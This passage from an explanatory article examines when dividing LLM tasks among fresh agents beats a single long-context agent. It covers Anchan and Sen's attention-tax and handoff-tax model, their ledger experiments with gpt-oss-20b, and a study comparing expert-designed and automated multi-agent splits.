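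They also suggest that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. This threshold is a loose guide, because their statistical model accounts for only about 37 per cent of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9 per cent, above the threshold, but the decentralised team scored slightly higher, at 66.4 per cent.

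### Attention tax and handoff tax

A PlanCraft task takes only a few steps, so a single agent's context stays short and starting a fresh one would help little. On a longer task, the growing context could do more harm than the notes would. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a model for finding the point at which this happens.

They measure cost in a unit that can be added up from step to step. If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, its *loss* is

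$$g = -\ln(1-\varepsilon).$$

The chance of getting every step right is then $e^{-G}$, where $G$ is the sum of the losses. For small error rates, the loss is almost the same as the error rate, so a 2 per cent chance of failure gives a loss of about 0.02.

The *attention tax* is the extra loss at a step from carrying a longer context than a fresh agent would. The *handoff tax* is the extra loss from starting with a note instead of the full history, not counting the benefit of the shorter context. For example, a note that omits an unsettled payment adds to the handoff tax.

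Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. They chose plausible numbers for it rather than measuring them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | Number of steps (transactions) | Varies |
| $c_0$ | Tokens in the task description | 1,000 |
| $k$ | Tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| $s$ | Tokens in a handoff note | 300 |
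| $\lambda$ | Extra loss per token of context | 0.000005 |
| $h$ | Handoff tax | 0.02 |
| $m$ | Steps each agent does before handing over | Varies |

In the simplest version, the loss rises in a straight line with the context load $c$, so $g(c) = g_0 + \lambda c$, where $g_0$ is 0.002 in the example. Suppose first that the split system hands over after every transaction. At step $t$, the single agent has $c_0 + kt$ tokens in front of it, while a fresh agent has only $c_0 + s + k$. The attention tax at that step is therefore

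$$a_t = \lambda\,[k(t-1) - s].$$

At every step after the first, the split system avoids $a_t$ but pays $h$. Adding these up from step 2 to step $L$, splitting wins when

$$L > \frac{2(h+\lambda s)}{\lambda k}.$$

For the ledger, that is $2(0.02+0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5$, so splitting does better from 22 transactions. The attention tax overtakes the handoff tax at the 12th transaction, but the earlier handoffs added more risk of error than they removed, and the split system needs another ten transactions to make up for that. At 22 transactions, both systems have about a 52 per cent chance of getting the whole ledger right.

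### How much should each agent do?

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful. An agent that does $m$ steps pays the handoff tax only once for all of them, though its context grows further before the next agent starts afresh. On a long task, the part of the average loss per step that depends on $m$ is

$$\frac{\lambda k m}{2} + \frac{h}{m}.$$

Doubling $m$ doubles the first term and halves the second. The sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

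$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}.$$

In the example this is $\sqrt{0.04/0.002} = 4.47$, so each agent should handle four or five transactions. The choice makes a large difference on a ledger of 100 transactions:

| Transactions per agent | Chance of getting all 100 right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 (no split) | 0.002% |

It also moves the crossover. With these numbers, agents that do five transactions each start to beat a single agent at the eighth transaction instead of the 22nd. The crossover formula therefore doesn't give a general limit below which splitting never helps.

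If accuracy doesn't depend on context, $\lambda$ is zero and every handoff only makes the result worse. This is the case in the information argument. Short inputs come close to it, which may be why Alizadeh and colleagues often found that recursion did worse than the plain model on shorter inputs. MAKER is at the other extreme. Its handoffs do almost no harm, so it can make a new call for every move.

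Accuracy seldom falls in a straight line as the context grows. If a model loses no accuracy until its context reaches a certain length, each agent should do as many steps as fit within that length. If the loss levels off instead, handing over to a new agent after every step may never help, even when handing over less often does. Anchan and Sen give an example in which handing over after every step is always worse than not handing over at all, but handing over after every two steps is better for any task of 28 steps or more.

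The delivery plan has a much smaller $k$ than the ledger, because its 200 lines add only about 5.5 tokens each. With the other numbers unchanged, one call per line would beat a single agent only on plans of more than about 1,560 lines. Four calls of 50 lines each would have a 16 per cent chance of producing a correct plan, compared with 14 per cent for a single agent. If the model's reasoning also stays in the context, each line could easily add ten times as many tokens, and the case for splitting would be far stronger.

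### When the answer is right but the format is lost

The model needs a measured curve of accuracy against context load. Anchan and Sen first measured one for gpt-oss-20b, with its reasoning set to low. They gave it 100 arithmetic problems of six operations each, twice at each of five context loads. To lengthen the context, they inserted ordinary prose without digits. At the very top, they instructed gpt-oss-20b to end with a line containing the word "ANSWER" and the result.

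| Context load (tokens) | Wrong number | Answer line missing | Either failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107 | 5.5% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2,117 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 8,023 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 31,641 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| 63,129 | 6.0% | 25.5% | 29.5% |

The arithmetic didn't get measurably worse, even with 63,000 tokens of filler, but the model left out the answer line more often as the filler grew. With the most filler, 51 responses lacked the line, and 47 of those still had the correct number. A person would accept those 47 answers, but a program looking for the line would reject them.

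So the same 1,000 responses support opposite decisions about splitting. If only the number matters, the curve is flat and a single agent should carry on, but if the line matters too, a fresh context could help. Using the steeper curve and an assumed handoff tax of 0.02, Anchan and Sen calculate that handing over after every step would start to beat using a single agent at 103 steps of 400 tokens, or at 20 steps of 2,000 tokens.

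A simpler remedy than splitting may be to repeat the instruction next to the question. Anchan and Sen expect this would fix much of the problem, but they didn't test it.

### The ledger test

Irrelevant prose is a mild kind of long context, because the model can ignore it. In their main experiment, Anchan and Sen had the same model work through ledgers in which later entries depend on earlier ones. Each ledger opens with a balance of 50,000 and includes deposits, withdrawals and percentage fees. It also includes holds, which set money aside, and releases, which return it three to twelve transactions later. A release gives only the hold's ID, so the model has to find the amount in the earlier entry. Reversals of earlier deposits and withdrawals work the same way. Each transaction came with enough administrative text to fill about 400 tokens.

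The single agent handled the whole ledger in one growing conversation, with one call per transaction. In the split version, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note with the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. Both systems had 512 tokens for each transaction, including reasoning, and worked on the same 100 ledgers at each length.

The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7 per cent per transaction, with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context, to 71 per cent above 36,000. Some of this increase had causes other than forgetting. A fee is a percentage of the balance, so a correct calculation on a wrong balance counts as another error, and some calls ran out of tokens. With the fees and truncated calls excluded, the rate still rose from 2.1 to 60 per cent. The agent's context also filled up with its own mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues showed can cause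 new ones. This experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of context length.

To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen ran the first 12 transactions of another 100 ledgers, then ran the next five twice, once from the full history and once from a note. The agents made fewer errors with the note. Excluding fees, 5.2 per cent of the transactions failed after the full history and 2.0 per cent after a note of the length used in the main test. The handoff tax is positive only because the calculation compares the errors made after the note with the even lower number expected from a context that short. The estimated tax is 0.036, which would cut the chance of getting the next five transactions right by about 3.5 per cent.

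That figure is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no handoff tax or with one five times the estimate. The best number of transactions per agent is 4.8 at the central estimate, close to the five they had chosen in advance, but would be about 11 at the top of the interval.

Anchan and Sen used the curve and the handoff tax to calculate how often each system should get every transaction right, leaving out fees, and carry the balance correctly through every note. The last two columns of the table use a simpler measure, whether the final balance was exactly right.

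| Transactions | Calculated: single / split | Observed: single / split | Final balance right: single | Final balance right: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 61% | 50% / 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% / 27% | 6% / 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% / 7% | 0% / 11% | 0% | 10% |

Splitting did better at all three lengths, and the calculation came within nine percentage points of the observed rate each time. The match for the single agent is a weak test because the curve came from the same runs. The match for the split system is a stronger test because none of its results went into the calculation. However, Anchan and Sen settled the details of the method after all the runs were complete, so the calculation wasn't a prediction made in advance.

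The experiments also didn't test the crossover, which the calculation puts at 10 transactions. The shortest ledgers had 20, and because the uncertainty range is 6 to 27, even those might have been below the crossover. The lead at that length was 15 ledgers out of 100, which is only just statistically significant. Runs with five or ten transactions would show whether a single agent does better on short ledgers, as the model implies when the handoff tax is positive.

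The budgets were not quite equal either. At 20 transactions, the split system wrote twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in notes. At 100, they wrote about the same amount, but the single agent read ten times as much because it reread the whole conversation on every call.

These results all come from one small model, gpt-oss-20b, with limited reasoning. A stronger model would probably lose accuracy more slowly as ledgers get longer and be able to handle longer ones without splitting. Even with splitting, gpt-oss-20b got nine out of ten of the longest ledgers wrong, so a firm would still need a program to check the balance.

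### A good split and several bad ones

Who designs the split can matter as much as the length of the task. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 588 problems, each containing tables of 30 days of share prices and the trades of two to six investors. The model has to work out on which dates each investor could have reached a profit target, and who could have done so first or last. These problems seem ideal for splitting because the calculations for different investors don't depend on each other.

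Jwalapuram and colleagues designed one split by hand. A model call reads the question and lists the investors and targets. For each investor, further calls extract the relevant prices, then do the calculations without the rest of the tables. An ordinary Python program makes these calls and compares the final dates. The baseline was a vote among five answers from the same model.

| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Expert's split | Cost of vote / split |
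|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.5% | 57.0% | 96.5% | $478 / $555 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.9% | 26.1% | 36.1% | $15 / $5 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 22.1% | 22.6% | $170 / $245 |

They also tested six systems that design their own team of agents. The best of these beat the vote by 6.0 points with GPT-5, at about twice the cost, and by 6.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B, at about five times the cost. None significantly helped GPT-4o. Others made the results much worse. MAS-Zero, for example, cost $9,239 with GPT-5 and scored 33.8 per cent, well below a single answer.

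The automated systems did no better than a vote on most established benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Lite, which tests whether a model can fix real software, GPT-5 scored 57.1 per cent with a vote and between 27 and 56 per cent with the six systems. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where MAS-Zero raised GPT-5's score from 33.9 to 38.2 per cent at eleven times the price.

Many of these systems amounted to an expensive vote rather than a real split of the work. AFlow, for example, settled on 14 designs, half of which just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In DyLAN, agents with different job titles agreed immediately in more than 90 per cent of cases when they ran on GPT-5.

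The expert's result reflects more than the use of several agents instead of one. A person found the right way to divide the problem and a Python program made the final comparison, while the baseline had neither. Anchan and Sen attribute the gain to shorter contexts. That is hard to judge, because Jwalapuram and colleagues describe the price tables as longer than 50,000 tokens in one place but report an average prompt of about 4,300 tokens in another. If the prompts were that short, GPT-5 probably gained more from the clear procedure and the code than from having less to read.

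GPT-4o kept making mistakes finding prices and calculating profits even when given one small job at a time. A fresh context can prevent errors caused by a long context, but not errors the model also makes in a short one.
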